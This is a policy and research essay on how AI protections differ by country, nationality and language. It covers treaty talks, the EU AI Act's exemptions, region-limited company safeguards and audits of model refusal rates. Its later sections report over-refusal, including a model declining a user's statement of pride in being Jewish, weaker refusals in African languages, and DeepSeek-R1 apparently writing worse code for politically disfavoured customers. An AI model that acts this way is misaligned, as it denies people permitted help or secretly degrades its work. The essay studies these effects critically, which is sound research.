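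In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the mandate shrank during the last night. He favours a treaty, but his account of the changes is specific. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument, no longer necessarily binding, with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

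The experts will write a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate.

In 1974 newly independent states and their allies could outvote Western governments on wars against colonial rule. They cannot do so in the CCW, which decides by consensus, so the states best able to build autonomous weapons can block a binding rule there. In 1899 the powers at The Hague protected their own soldiers from expanding bullets and left others out, but by blocking a ban on autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States left their own soldiers without its protection too.

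### Language models in war

Anthropic has confirmed that American defence and intelligence agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, planning, cyber operations and simulation. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in its 2026 conflict with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, did not name the models, but said that the tools helped staff sift large amounts of data and that people always made the final decision on what to shoot.

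Accounts of particular operations are less certain. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that the military had used Claude through Palantir's software in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic declined to say whether the military had used Claude in any particular operation. Newspapers also reported that Claude had helped identify targets in Iran.

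If those reports are right, the uses could still comply with Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, because a person may have approved every strike. How much that approval protects people on the ground depends on how long the person spends on each target and whether they can check the model's reasons. None of the companies' published weapons terms sets a minimum.

### Whether poorer countries are the testing ground

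Some critics of military AI argue that armies try it first on people in poorer countries. The dum-dum bullet and the air policing of Iraq are precedents, and several recent cases fit the argument. The Pentagon's Project Maven, a programme for recognising objects in drone video, was first used in 2017 against Islamic State in the Middle East. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones to hunt retreating fighters. The drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though the panel did not establish that one had chosen a victim by itself.

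In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often spent about twenty seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

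The war in Ukraine counts heavily against the general claim. Both armies have used drones that can follow a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and in 2025 a Ukrainian government programme began inviting foreign companies to test weapons at the front. Ukraine is poorer than most of Europe, but its own government chose these tests. Its drones attack soldiers from Russia, a nuclear power that the World Bank classed as a high-income country in 2024.

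Russia can also reply in kind, and does. This is consistent with the retaliation model, in which a strong enemy encourages restraint, because the threat of retaliation deters only when each side expects the other to hold back as long as it does. With no agreed ban on these drones, neither army had reason to expect that. Similarly, Germany and the United States both began using sound-homing torpedoes against each other's fleets in 1943.

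Armies test weapons where they are fighting, and since 1990 the United States has fought mostly in poorer countries, so the early use of Maven in the Middle East would look the same whether or not anyone in the Pentagon thought the people there mattered less. Better evidence would be an army that accepted a rate of error in one place and refused it in another. +972's sources said officers knew Lavender was wrong about roughly one person in ten. If the same army would not act on such a list when its own citizens lived next door to the suspects, the comparison with colonial warfare would be much stronger.

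## AI laws and product protections that apply only in some countries

The American contracts of 2026 protect people mainly based on nationality, while the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, does so mainly based on location. A Kenyan student in Paris has the Act's full protection, but a French citizen who moves to Nairobi loses most of it.

### Whom the AI Act binds and protects

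Article 2 applies the Act to providers, meaning those who develop AI systems and put them on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. It also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, if they are in the EU. Foreign providers and deployers are covered if a system's output "is used in the Union", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which reproduces the amended text. A Texas firm that ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon therefore has to comply. The Act also applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union".

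The civil liberties group Statewatch concludes from those last words, in *Automating Authority*, that people applying for visas from abroad enjoy none of the Act's protections. This is slightly overstated. Once the relevant rules start to apply, an EU consulate that uses software to assess applicants in Lagos will have to use a system that its maker has tested and have a member of staff oversee it, and applicants will benefit from both. But unlike a person in Paris, they will have no right under the Act to an explanation of the software's part in a refusal. Statewatch notes that EU data protection law or the Charter of Fundamental Rights might give them that right.

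### The banned practices

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans several practices outright. It prohibits social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated situations or out of proportion to what they did. It also prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them, building face databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately, and reading employees' or pupils' emotions. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) that the Act forbids the use of this facial recognition but not its sale.

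Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had made thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Providers of ordinary image generators also break the new rules if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the providers lack adequate safeguards. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so its ban on use does not apply to a private individual making such images at home, and those cases are left to criminal law.

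The bans have so far depended heavily on voluntary compliance. A year after the original bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban. A woman in Brussels may therefore have nobody to complain to, even though she has the same protection on paper as a woman in Madrid.

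### Military and national security uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army, a police force or a private contractor. According to the preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*), the legislators excluded these systems because they thought international law a better framework for military AI and because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

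Unlike the colonial exemption, this one removes protection from Europeans and foreigners alike. But in practice, a European army will mostly use its targeting systems against foreigners, who then have to rely on the law of war.

The exemption may matter more at home. If a police force calls a climate protest a threat to national security, it could try to watch the protesters with systems that the Act would otherwise restrict. That would be the reverse of what Britain wanted to do in 1933, when it sought to escape a ban on bombing by calling bombing police work. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, the exclusions must be read narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The EU's highest court might also require a narrow reading. In 2020 it ruled that EU privacy law applied when Britain made phone companies hand over bulk data to its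 intelligence agencies, even though Britain invoked national security. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, the exemption is in tension with such rulings, and national security will probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary public security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU with 46 member states, adopted its own AI convention in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it that September. The convention excludes national defence entirely. Parties also need not apply it to their national security activities, on the understanding that those activities respect democratic institutions and comply with applicable international law, including human rights law.

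That condition mostly restates duties that states already have, though it sounds stronger than anything in the AI Act's exemption. The word "applicable" also carries over any limits on where those duties apply. The United States holds that its main human rights treaty does not cover its conduct abroad. But the European Court of Human Rights held in 2023 that Britain owed privacy rights to people outside the country whose messages its agencies intercepted in Britain. So even if both countries ratified the convention, the same clause would give a Kenyan in Nairobi some protection against British surveillance and, on the American view, none against American surveillance.

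### Policing and migration

The Act classes most police and border systems as "high-risk", so authorities may use them but will have to meet requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The annex reproduced by SpringLex (2024) includes lie detectors for migration officials in this group. The Act bans employers from using software to read workers' emotions but lets border guards use it on asylum seekers. Its ban on making predictions from a profile covers only criminal offences, so an agency may still profile travellers to predict who will overstay a visa. Campaigners tried and failed to extend this ban to migration.

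Outsiders will also find it harder to learn which AI systems border agencies use. Article 49 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but systems for policing, migration and asylum go into a non-public section. The Act does not apply to foreign police forces and international organisations when they cooperate with European ones, provided they offer "adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights. Statewatch warns that European police could send data to a body such as Interpol, have it analysed in ways the Act forbids, and use the results at home. The Act does not define adequate safeguards, and its preamble leaves that judgement to the authorities that supervise how police and courts use AI. Ireland has opted out of several of the policing rules.

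Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
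| High-risk uses such as hiring, policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Large EU policing and migration databases already in use by August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The last of these falls slightly short of the "total exemption" Statewatch calls it, since the Article 5 bans still apply to the databases, which get only five months longer to comply than other existing public systems. It is more troubling that the EU's visa, entry and travel-authorisation systems hold data almost entirely on people from outside the EU. Two of them will use algorithms to judge whether a traveller poses a "security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk". The extra delay therefore affects mostly foreigners, even though the rule does not name them.

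### Why companies may export a banned system

Under the EU AI Act, a company in Lyon may not sell a social scoring system in the EU but, on a literal reading, may sell one to a government in Central Asia. Article 5 bans "placing on the market", defined as making a system available for the first time on the Union market, and "putting into service", defined as supplying it for first use in the Union, so neither term covers a sale abroad. The company might well break the law if it scored the foreign citizens itself, because the Act binds deployers established in the EU and Article 5 also bans "use", with no limit on where the victims are.

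The European Parliament tried to close this gap. Its June 2023 negotiating position would have covered EU-based providers that sold systems banned under Article 5 outside the EU. Amnesty International welcomed the possible limit on exports but warned of another loophole, for permitted high-risk systems developed solely for export. When lawmakers seemed ready to give up the export rule during the final talks, Amnesty accused them of a "flagrant double-standard". Amnesty's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* cites the use of French, Swedish and Dutch companies' surveillance technology in China's programmes against the Uyghurs, and Israeli police's use of a Dutch company's cameras in East Jerusalem. Negotiators dropped the rule, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, later confirmed that companies would be free to export what they could not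 sell at home.

The negotiators met in private and published no reason for dropping the rule. The Act's preamble gives long justifications for many of its other limits but none for this one. Most of the bans rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The rule may have been dropped because exports belong more naturally to trade policy, but the Act already combines two legal bases and could have had a third. The EU has also restricted exports for humanitarian reasons before. Since 2005 it has banned the export of equipment whose only practical use is execution or torture, and since 2021 it has been able to require a licence to export some surveillance technology that a buyer might use for repression.

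Lack of power abroad does not explain the gap in protection, because the EU can stop a company in Lyon from selling to the Chinese police. Nobody blames the EU for such sales by Chinese companies, which it cannot stop.

One better objection to an export ban is that a buyer who cannot get a product from Europe may buy it elsewhere. Another is that some of the bans depend on the setting. The same emotion-reading software is illegal in an office and legal in a clinic, and a customs officer cannot tell from the product where the buyer will install it. An export rule tied to Article 5 might also have missed the cameras that Amnesty complained about, because the Act bans certain police uses of facial recognition and not the product. (Amnesty also wanted a full ban on the product.) These objections are weak against banning exports of an app built to undress people in photographs, which has the same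 purpose everywhere. The preamble to the 2026 amendments describes the resulting images as "sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women". That description applies equally to images of women in Brazil, but the AI Act does not stop a European company from selling such an app to customers there.

Of all the limits in the Act, this is the closest to the colonial pattern. Legislators had a text that would have protected outsiders, the reason for the ban applied to those outsiders too, and the text was dropped without a public argument. An important difference is that the 1899 declaration left its parties free to shoot colonised people with expanding bullets themselves, whereas the AI Act leaves a European company free to supply someone else. The importing country can pass its own ban, but that possibility offers little protection to people whose own government is the customer.

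### Protections that companies offer only where the law requires them

A company that runs a service worldwide can usually take a safeguard it has built for one country and switch it on in the others. It therefore cannot cite limited jurisdiction, as a legislature can, as a reason for leaving users elsewhere unprotected.

On 14 January 2026, after regulators in several countries acted over Grok, X announced two restrictions. Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, for any user anywhere. It would also stop generating new images of real people in such clothes, but only in places where this was illegal. X did not list those places. Elon Musk, who controls the company, said what Grok allowed would vary with each country's laws.

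The second restriction depends on where the user is, regardless of where the victim is. A man in a country without such a law could still make an image of a woman in Britain, where the law is meant to protect her. Britain can't easily act against him, but X could have blocked the request. The EU's December ban now requires Grok's provider to have adequate safeguards in the EU, but not for users elsewhere.

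Meta's treatment of personal data varied even more closely with local law. In mid-2024 the company told Europeans that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, and gave them a form to object. It then paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. Meta offered Australians no such form, and in September 2024 its global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, confirmed to an Australian Senate inquiry that the company was already using adults' public posts, some from as long ago as 2007. She said Europeans had the option because of European law.

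Meta offered the objection form in more places as other authorities demanded it. Brazil's regulator suspended Meta's training in July 2024 and lifted the suspension at the end of August, once Meta had agreed to notify Brazilians and make objecting easier. Training in the EU started in May 2025, again with a right to object. Meta had already built the form, so it could have offered it to Australians with little extra work, though it would have lost the data of those who objected. By contrast, LinkedIn, a social network owned by Microsoft, gave Americans a setting to opt out of AI training in September 2024, though no general federal privacy law required it to. It still protected Europeans more, because at first it did not use their data for AI training at all.

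European law could also change. The Commission has proposed amending the EU's data protection rules, but the proposals were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

In 2023, OpenAI responded to an Italian order with protections that differed in geographic scope. Italy's data protection authority had objected, among other things, that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it on 28 April, with new users there required to give a date of birth. It also gave people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form to object to training on their data. On 25 April, it had given users everywhere a switch to keep their conversations out of training.

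The age check, which was the protection for teenagers, had the narrowest scope of the three, although thirteen-year-olds in Italy are no more vulnerable than those elsewhere. OpenAI later introduced parental controls worldwide, in September 2025, a month after the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour so it could give minors a more restricted version. This time the EU got the measure some weeks after everyone else because of what OpenAI called regional requirements, so the strict privacy laws that produce some protections can also delay others.

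### When one market's rule spreads

Companies sometimes apply one market's rule everywhere, a pattern the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". They do this when they need the business of a strict market and one version of their product is cheaper than two. If this were the usual outcome in AI, people outside a law's jurisdiction would worry much less about its narrow scope.

OpenAI's worldwide training switch looks like an example of this, since it arrived just before the Italian deadline. But Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, said it came from months of earlier work and not from Italy's order. She had reasons to say so, and the timing alone doesn't show whether the order prompted the switch.

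Facebook's face recognition, which suggested names for people in photographs, is a better-documented and less encouraging example. In 2012, after a review by the Irish regulator, Facebook switched it off in Europe but kept it running elsewhere for years. Users in Illinois then sued under a state law that lets individuals claim at least $1,000 for each violation. In September 2019, weeks after an appeal court allowed the case to go ahead, Facebook turned face recognition off by default for new users around the world. It settled the case for $650 million, and in November 2021 it shut the system down and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

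Facebook gave public concern and unclear rules as its reasons, and American federal regulators had also put pressure on it, so the change cannot be attributed to Illinois alone. Still, the order of events fits the retaliation model. After a recommendation from a regulator in Dublin, Facebook changed the product only in Europe. People in Nairobi gained the same protection after a court case with possible damages in the billions of dollars, although no law had required Facebook to protect them.

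Whether an AI rule's protection extends abroad also depends on where in the system the company puts the safeguard. The preamble to the EU's 2026 amendments lists several ways to stop a model from producing intimate images. Two of them, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, change the model itself, so they apply to everyone who uses that model. However, a company can limit filters and usage restrictions to European users. The EU accepts any of these measures as long as they work inside its market.

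## How model refusals vary with the target's identity and the user's language

A model offered worldwide under a usage policy that protects everyone may still refuse to write an attack on one nationality but agree to write the same attack on another. Protection would then be limited in practice, even though the policy's wording treats both nationalities alike. To look for such limits, researchers change one detail of a request, such as the target group or the language, and compare how often models refuse.

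Changing the target of a harmful request tests whom a model protects more directly than changing the language does, because the user making the request is not the person who needs protection. If a man in Lagos asks in Yoruba how to track down his former wife, a model that helps him puts her in danger. She probably speaks Yoruba too, so weak refusals in a language tend to endanger the people who live among its speakers.

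### Where uneven coverage comes from

Models learn to refuse from examples, so which groups their refusals protect depends partly on which examples a developer collects. If the collection has thousands of insults aimed at Mexicans and a handful aimed at Taoists, the model gets far more training in refusing the first kind.

The people who rate a model's answers also affect what it refuses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company uses workers from outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". A rater who has never heard a particular Nigerian slur is unlikely to mark down an answer that contains it.

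Developers then find only the failures they test for. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on those models in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. These languages have billions of speakers, but none originated in sub-Saharan Africa. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures how well refusals carry over from English to Somali, cites a 2025 survey that found that safety research in general centres strongly on English.

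Filters can add their own errors. When a filter on Claude Fable 5 detects a risky topic, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic tuned these filters cautiously and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher for a small group, such as speakers of a language the filter handles badly, without raising the average much.

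### Attacks on different nationalities

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, carried out the most direct test of whether refusals depend on the target's nationality. They took 800 requests for toxic text from an existing collection and replaced the target of each with a blank. One request asked for a blog post suggesting that a group was unworthy of good education and healthcare. They filled each blank with each of 41 groups, making 32,800 prompts. The groups were 21 nationalities (from the three most populous countries in each of seven regions), ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations.

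They sent the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. They ran Gemini twice, once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with it blocking only text very likely to be unsafe. They then sorted the answers into refusals, full compliance and partial refusals, in which the model wrote the text but added a disclaimer.

The models refused most of the time. In a sample of 500 answers that two people checked by hand, 86 per cent were refusals. But the rate depended on the target. Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every model, so the models protected them unusually well. Americans, Canadians and French people were consistently among the least refused. The other highly refused nationalities varied by model:

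- Chinese and Iranians in GPT-4o
- Ethiopians and Congolese in Llama
- Ethiopians, Turks and Indians in Gemini

The differences between nationalities were statistically significant in every model, but with 16,800 answers per model, even a small difference can be significant. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, is a better guide to the size of the differences. The published figures imply values between about 0.16 and 0.23, so the target's nationality had a real but modest effect.

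The models were more willing to write an attack on Americans than on Mexicans. This fits poorly with the comparison to colonial weapons law, because American companies built all three models, and if the companies had protected their own people first, Americans would have been among the most protected targets.

The results for other groups were similar. Llama and Gemini refused most often when the targets were transgender people and least often when they were men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. All the models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims, and less often for Christians and atheists. When Khorramrouz and Levy combined a well-protected nationality with a less protected gender, as in "Mexican men", the refusal rate usually fell between the rates for each identity alone. They conclude that the models protect marginalised groups better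 than dominant ones.

Taoists do not fit that conclusion. They are a small minority in every English-speaking country, yet the models protected them less than any other religious group. A simpler explanation is that developers collected many examples of the hatred common in American public life and few of other kinds. On this view, a group's protection depends on how much attention hatred of it has received in the United States, so the models would reflect American concerns without favouring Americans.

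A developer might defend the difference on the grounds that hateful text about Mexicans is more likely to contribute to real discrimination than hateful text about Canadians. That would justify extra care over Mexicans, but it would not justify writing the text about Canadians, which the developer could have the model refuse as well.

The study used only English and ran each prompt once. Its automatic sorting of responses was very accurate for refusals but poor at separating compliance from partial refusal, so the rankings by refusal are more reliable than those by compliance. The text at issue was mostly insults and stereotypes, and a model that protects Mexicans well against these might not protect them equally well against fraud or surveillance.

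### Why raw refusal rates can mislead

Khorramrouz and Levy could compare groups fairly because they used the same requests for each. Many test collections use different prompts for each group, and some groups appear mostly in harmful prompts while others appear mostly in harmless ones. An invented example with 100 prompts about each of three groups shows the problem.

| Group | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Raw refusal rate | Adjusted rate |
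|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islanders | 80 | 20 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Highlanders | 20 | 80 | 90% | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| Valley people | 50 | 50 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 35% |

The model treats islanders and highlanders identically, but its raw refusal rate is almost three times as high for islanders because most prompts about them are harmful. The raw rate is also higher for valley people than for highlanders, even though the model helps with 40 per cent of the attacks on valley people and only 10 per cent of those on highlanders.

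The adjusted rate corrects for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts, namely the mix in the whole test:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate for harmful prompts × share of harmful prompts in the test) + (refusal rate for harmless prompts × share of harmless prompts in the test)

Half of all prompts in the example are harmful, so the adjusted rate for valley people is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35, or 35 per cent.

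Even an adjusted rate can hide differences in how a model treats groups. If the model refused 70 per cent of harmful prompts about a fourth group and 30 per cent of harmless ones, its adjusted rate for that group would also be 50 per cent. But it would help with more attacks on the group's members than on islanders, and refuse more ordinary questions about them. Researchers therefore need to report both the harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful prompts that a model helps with) and the over-refusal rate (the share of harmless prompts that it refuses).

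### An audit of 21 open models

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open-weight models. They used four collections of English prompts, and two of the models judged all the answers, including their own. The comparison between groups relies mainly on ToxiGen, a collection of roughly 250,000 machine-written prompts, half of them hateful, about 13 groups.

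Hasan and Biswas also calculated a toxicity-adjusted refusal gap, which is a group's raw refusal rate minus its adjusted rate. The gap measures how far the mix of prompts distorts the raw rate. In the invented example, it is plus 24 points for islanders, minus 24 for highlanders and zero for valley people, who have the weakest protection. In their detailed results, Hasan and Biswas label positive gaps "over-protection", but their formula does not support that reading.

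The gaps on ToxiGen were small. The largest in the detailed results was 1.16 percentage points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about physical disability. Hasan and Biswas mention a gap of 2.16 points for the European model Teuken, but the largest in their detailed results for that model is 0.88. Either way, the mix of prompts explains little of the difference between groups in ToxiGen.

The harmful compliance rates are more informative. These are the percentages of hateful ToxiGen prompts that five of the models helped with, by target:

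| Model and origin | Chinese | Mexican | Middle Eastern | Muslim | Women | Mental disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B, India | 2.96 | 3.56 | 2.93 | 3.95 | 4.58 | 8.99 |
| Jais-7B, Middle East | 3.61 | 2.21 | 2.65 | 1.37 | 3.80 | 2.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, China | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, United States | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, China | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

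Hasan and Biswas found that smaller and regional models often had larger differences between groups. This is true in percentage points, partly because those models helped with more attacks of every kind. In relative terms, DeepSeek's small model was more uneven than Airavata. It helped with 0.59 per cent of attacks on Jews, about twelve times its rate for attacks on people with mental disabilities.

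Jais comes closest to favouring an in-group, because it was least likely to help with attacks on Muslims. But it helped with attacks on Middle Eastern people more often than with attacks on Mexicans. Neither Chinese model in the table protected Chinese people especially well. ToxiGen has no separate category for Americans or Europeans, so it cannot show whether Western models favour them.

Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models consistently fail to block attacks on disabled people, but their detailed results do not support this. Airavata did far worse on mental disability than on any other category, but most of the other models did not, and DeepSeek's small model did best on it.

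For the safest models, even the ranking of groups is doubtful. One judge found that Llama-3.1-8B helped with 0.11 per cent of the hateful prompts, and the other found 1.12 per cent. This tenfold disagreement is larger than the model's differences between groups. The judges agreed much more closely on over-refusal.

### When refusals block a group's own speech

A high refusal rate can keep members of a group from getting help with talking about themselves, even though it may look like strong protection. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 per cent of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 11.5 per cent of those about Latinos and 16.3 per cent of those about Jews. Hasan and Biswas quote a case in which a user wrote of loving their people and being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

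Under-protection exposes a group to other people's attacks, and over-refusal denies a useful tool to the group and anyone who writes about it. A model can fail in both ways, as Airavata did. It refused half of the harmless ToxiGen prompts but had the highest harmful compliance rate of all 21 models. Across the models, the two failures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

A developer can protect a group without silencing it. On a collection of borderline requests, Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8 per cent of the harmless prompts and helped with 0.16 per cent of the harmful ones. Khorramrouz and Levy used only hostile prompts, so they did not test whether the models that protected Mexicans well also refused Mexicans asking about their own history.

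### Refusals in other languages

Tests of African languages show the largest gaps in refusal rates between languages. *LSR* (2026) compared matching harmful prompts in English and four West African languages, and found that refusal rates fell from about 90 per cent in English to between 35 and 55 per cent in the others. *AfriGuard* (2026) covered ten African languages and found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of them, and higher rates for the same prompts in English. Amharic and Swahili were among the few exceptions.

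Part of such a gap may come from how refusals are counted. *AfriGuard* used two programs to decide whether an answer was a refusal, and its own program counted more refusals in the African languages than the standard one did, possibly because it could process longer answers without cutting them off.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this problem by having people check the answers. Government AI institutes and offices from nine jurisdictions, including Kenya, Singapore, Japan and the European Union, tested two open models in ten languages. On average, Mistral Large gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and Gemma 2 did so 73.7 per cent of the time. The rates tended to be slightly lower in other languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English rate.

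Japanese and Mandarin also lagged behind English, so the gap did not simply follow the wealth or number of a language's speakers. For Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories of harm, so a Kenyan's protection depended heavily on which model the people around her used. But English had the weakest privacy protection, trailing the best language by 8 points in one model and 14 in the other.

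An automatic judge disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Studies that rely on automatic judges alone could therefore miss a gap of this size or report one that does not exist.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in languages with little training text, even though they had learned to distinguish such requests from harmless ones. Researchers could tell from the models' internal activity which requests were harmful, although the signal was weaker than in widely used languages. This is evidence against poor comprehension as the reason for weak refusals in these languages.

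Leading commercial models do much better, at least in the languages their developers test. In April 2026 Anthropic published results by language for several Claude models. The table gives the share of harmful requests a model handled safely and the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Language | Opus 4.6: handled safely | Opus 4.6: over-refusal | Mythos Preview: handled safely | Mythos Preview: over-refusal |
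|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.37% | 0.39% | 97.64% | 0.03% |
| Arabic | 99.71% | 1.09% | 97.90% | 0.05% |
| Mandarin | 99.36% | 0.57% | 97.53% | 0.08% |
| French | 99.16% | 0.61% | 97.78% | 0.04% |
| Korean | 99.51% | 0.81% | 98.01% | 0.08% |
| Russian | 99.20% | 0.40% | 97.97% | 0.05% |
| Hindi | 99.59% | 1.11% | 98.06% | 0.06% |

Opus 4.6 was least safe in English. In Arabic and Hindi, it gave fewer harmful answers than in English but refused harmless questions almost three times as often. Arabic and Hindi speakers were therefore better protected from one another but got a slightly less useful product. These differences almost disappeared in the newer Mythos Preview.

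Anthropic's September 2026 results for Fable 5.1 combine the seven languages. The model handled 94.67 per cent of harmful requests safely without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its chat product, and 99.53 per cent with them. It refused no harmless requests without the instructions and 0.34 per cent with them. Anthropic grades strictly, and most of the drop from the previous model involved illegal drugs. But a combined figure can hide a weaker result in one language. If each language had the same number of prompts, six scores of 96 per cent and one of 86.7 per cent would also average 94.67 per cent.

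Over-refusal across languages also seems to be shrinking. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions to four commercial models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 questions (0.44 per cent), but 14 of those were in Swahili or Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

Safety training may also make permitted answers less helpful without causing a refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) proposes measuring this by comparing a model's answers before and after the training. The loss in helpfulness in a language is the share of comparisons in which the earlier answer is more helpful. Subtracting the loss in English gives the extra loss for speakers of that language. For example, if the earlier answer is more helpful in 40 per cent of comparisons in Swahili and 30 per cent in English, the extra loss for Swahili speakers is 10 percentage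 points.

### How models value people in different countries

Some researchers have asked whether models value the lives of different nationalities differently. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models compare outcomes such as saving a certain number of people in one country or another. It then fitted a curve for each country to the choices, with each additional life adding a little less value than the one before. Comparing two countries' curves gives an exchange rate, which is how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to a given number in the other.

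GPT-4o valued lives in the United States much less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. The paper rightly calls this morally concerning. It is also the opposite of in-group bias, since an American company built the model.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) disputes the idea that a model has one stable set of such values. It found that models ranked countries differently depending on the context in which they were deployed. If so, an exchange rate from one test is weak evidence of how the same model would act as a hospital assistant or a travel agent. The choices in these tests are also hypothetical, and a model that ranks lives unequally when forced to choose might still give every patient the same advice.

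Unequal numbers aren't always unfair, either. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) studied how much compensation models would give people in different countries for a one-hour delay. The amounts varied between models and with the wording of the question. A lower sum in a poorer country could reflect local wages and prices, or the model could be treating a Kenyan's hour as worth less than a German's. The study leaves this open because there is no agreed standard of fairness.

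A model can also serve a country badly because it has too little information about that country. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), models predicted how people in different countries would answer a survey of values. The Chinese model GLM-4-9B's predictions for Iraqis, including how far they trust their families, were often closer to American answers than the real Iraqi answers were, probably because models are trained on far more text about the United States. An Iraqi charity that used the model to plan a programme could get a misleading picture of Iraqi society, even though nobody had intended to exclude Iraqis.

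### DeepSeek and groups the Chinese government disfavours

The most troubling evidence concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank in Tibet, and sent the model each combination five times. The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks, so they should not have affected the code's quality.

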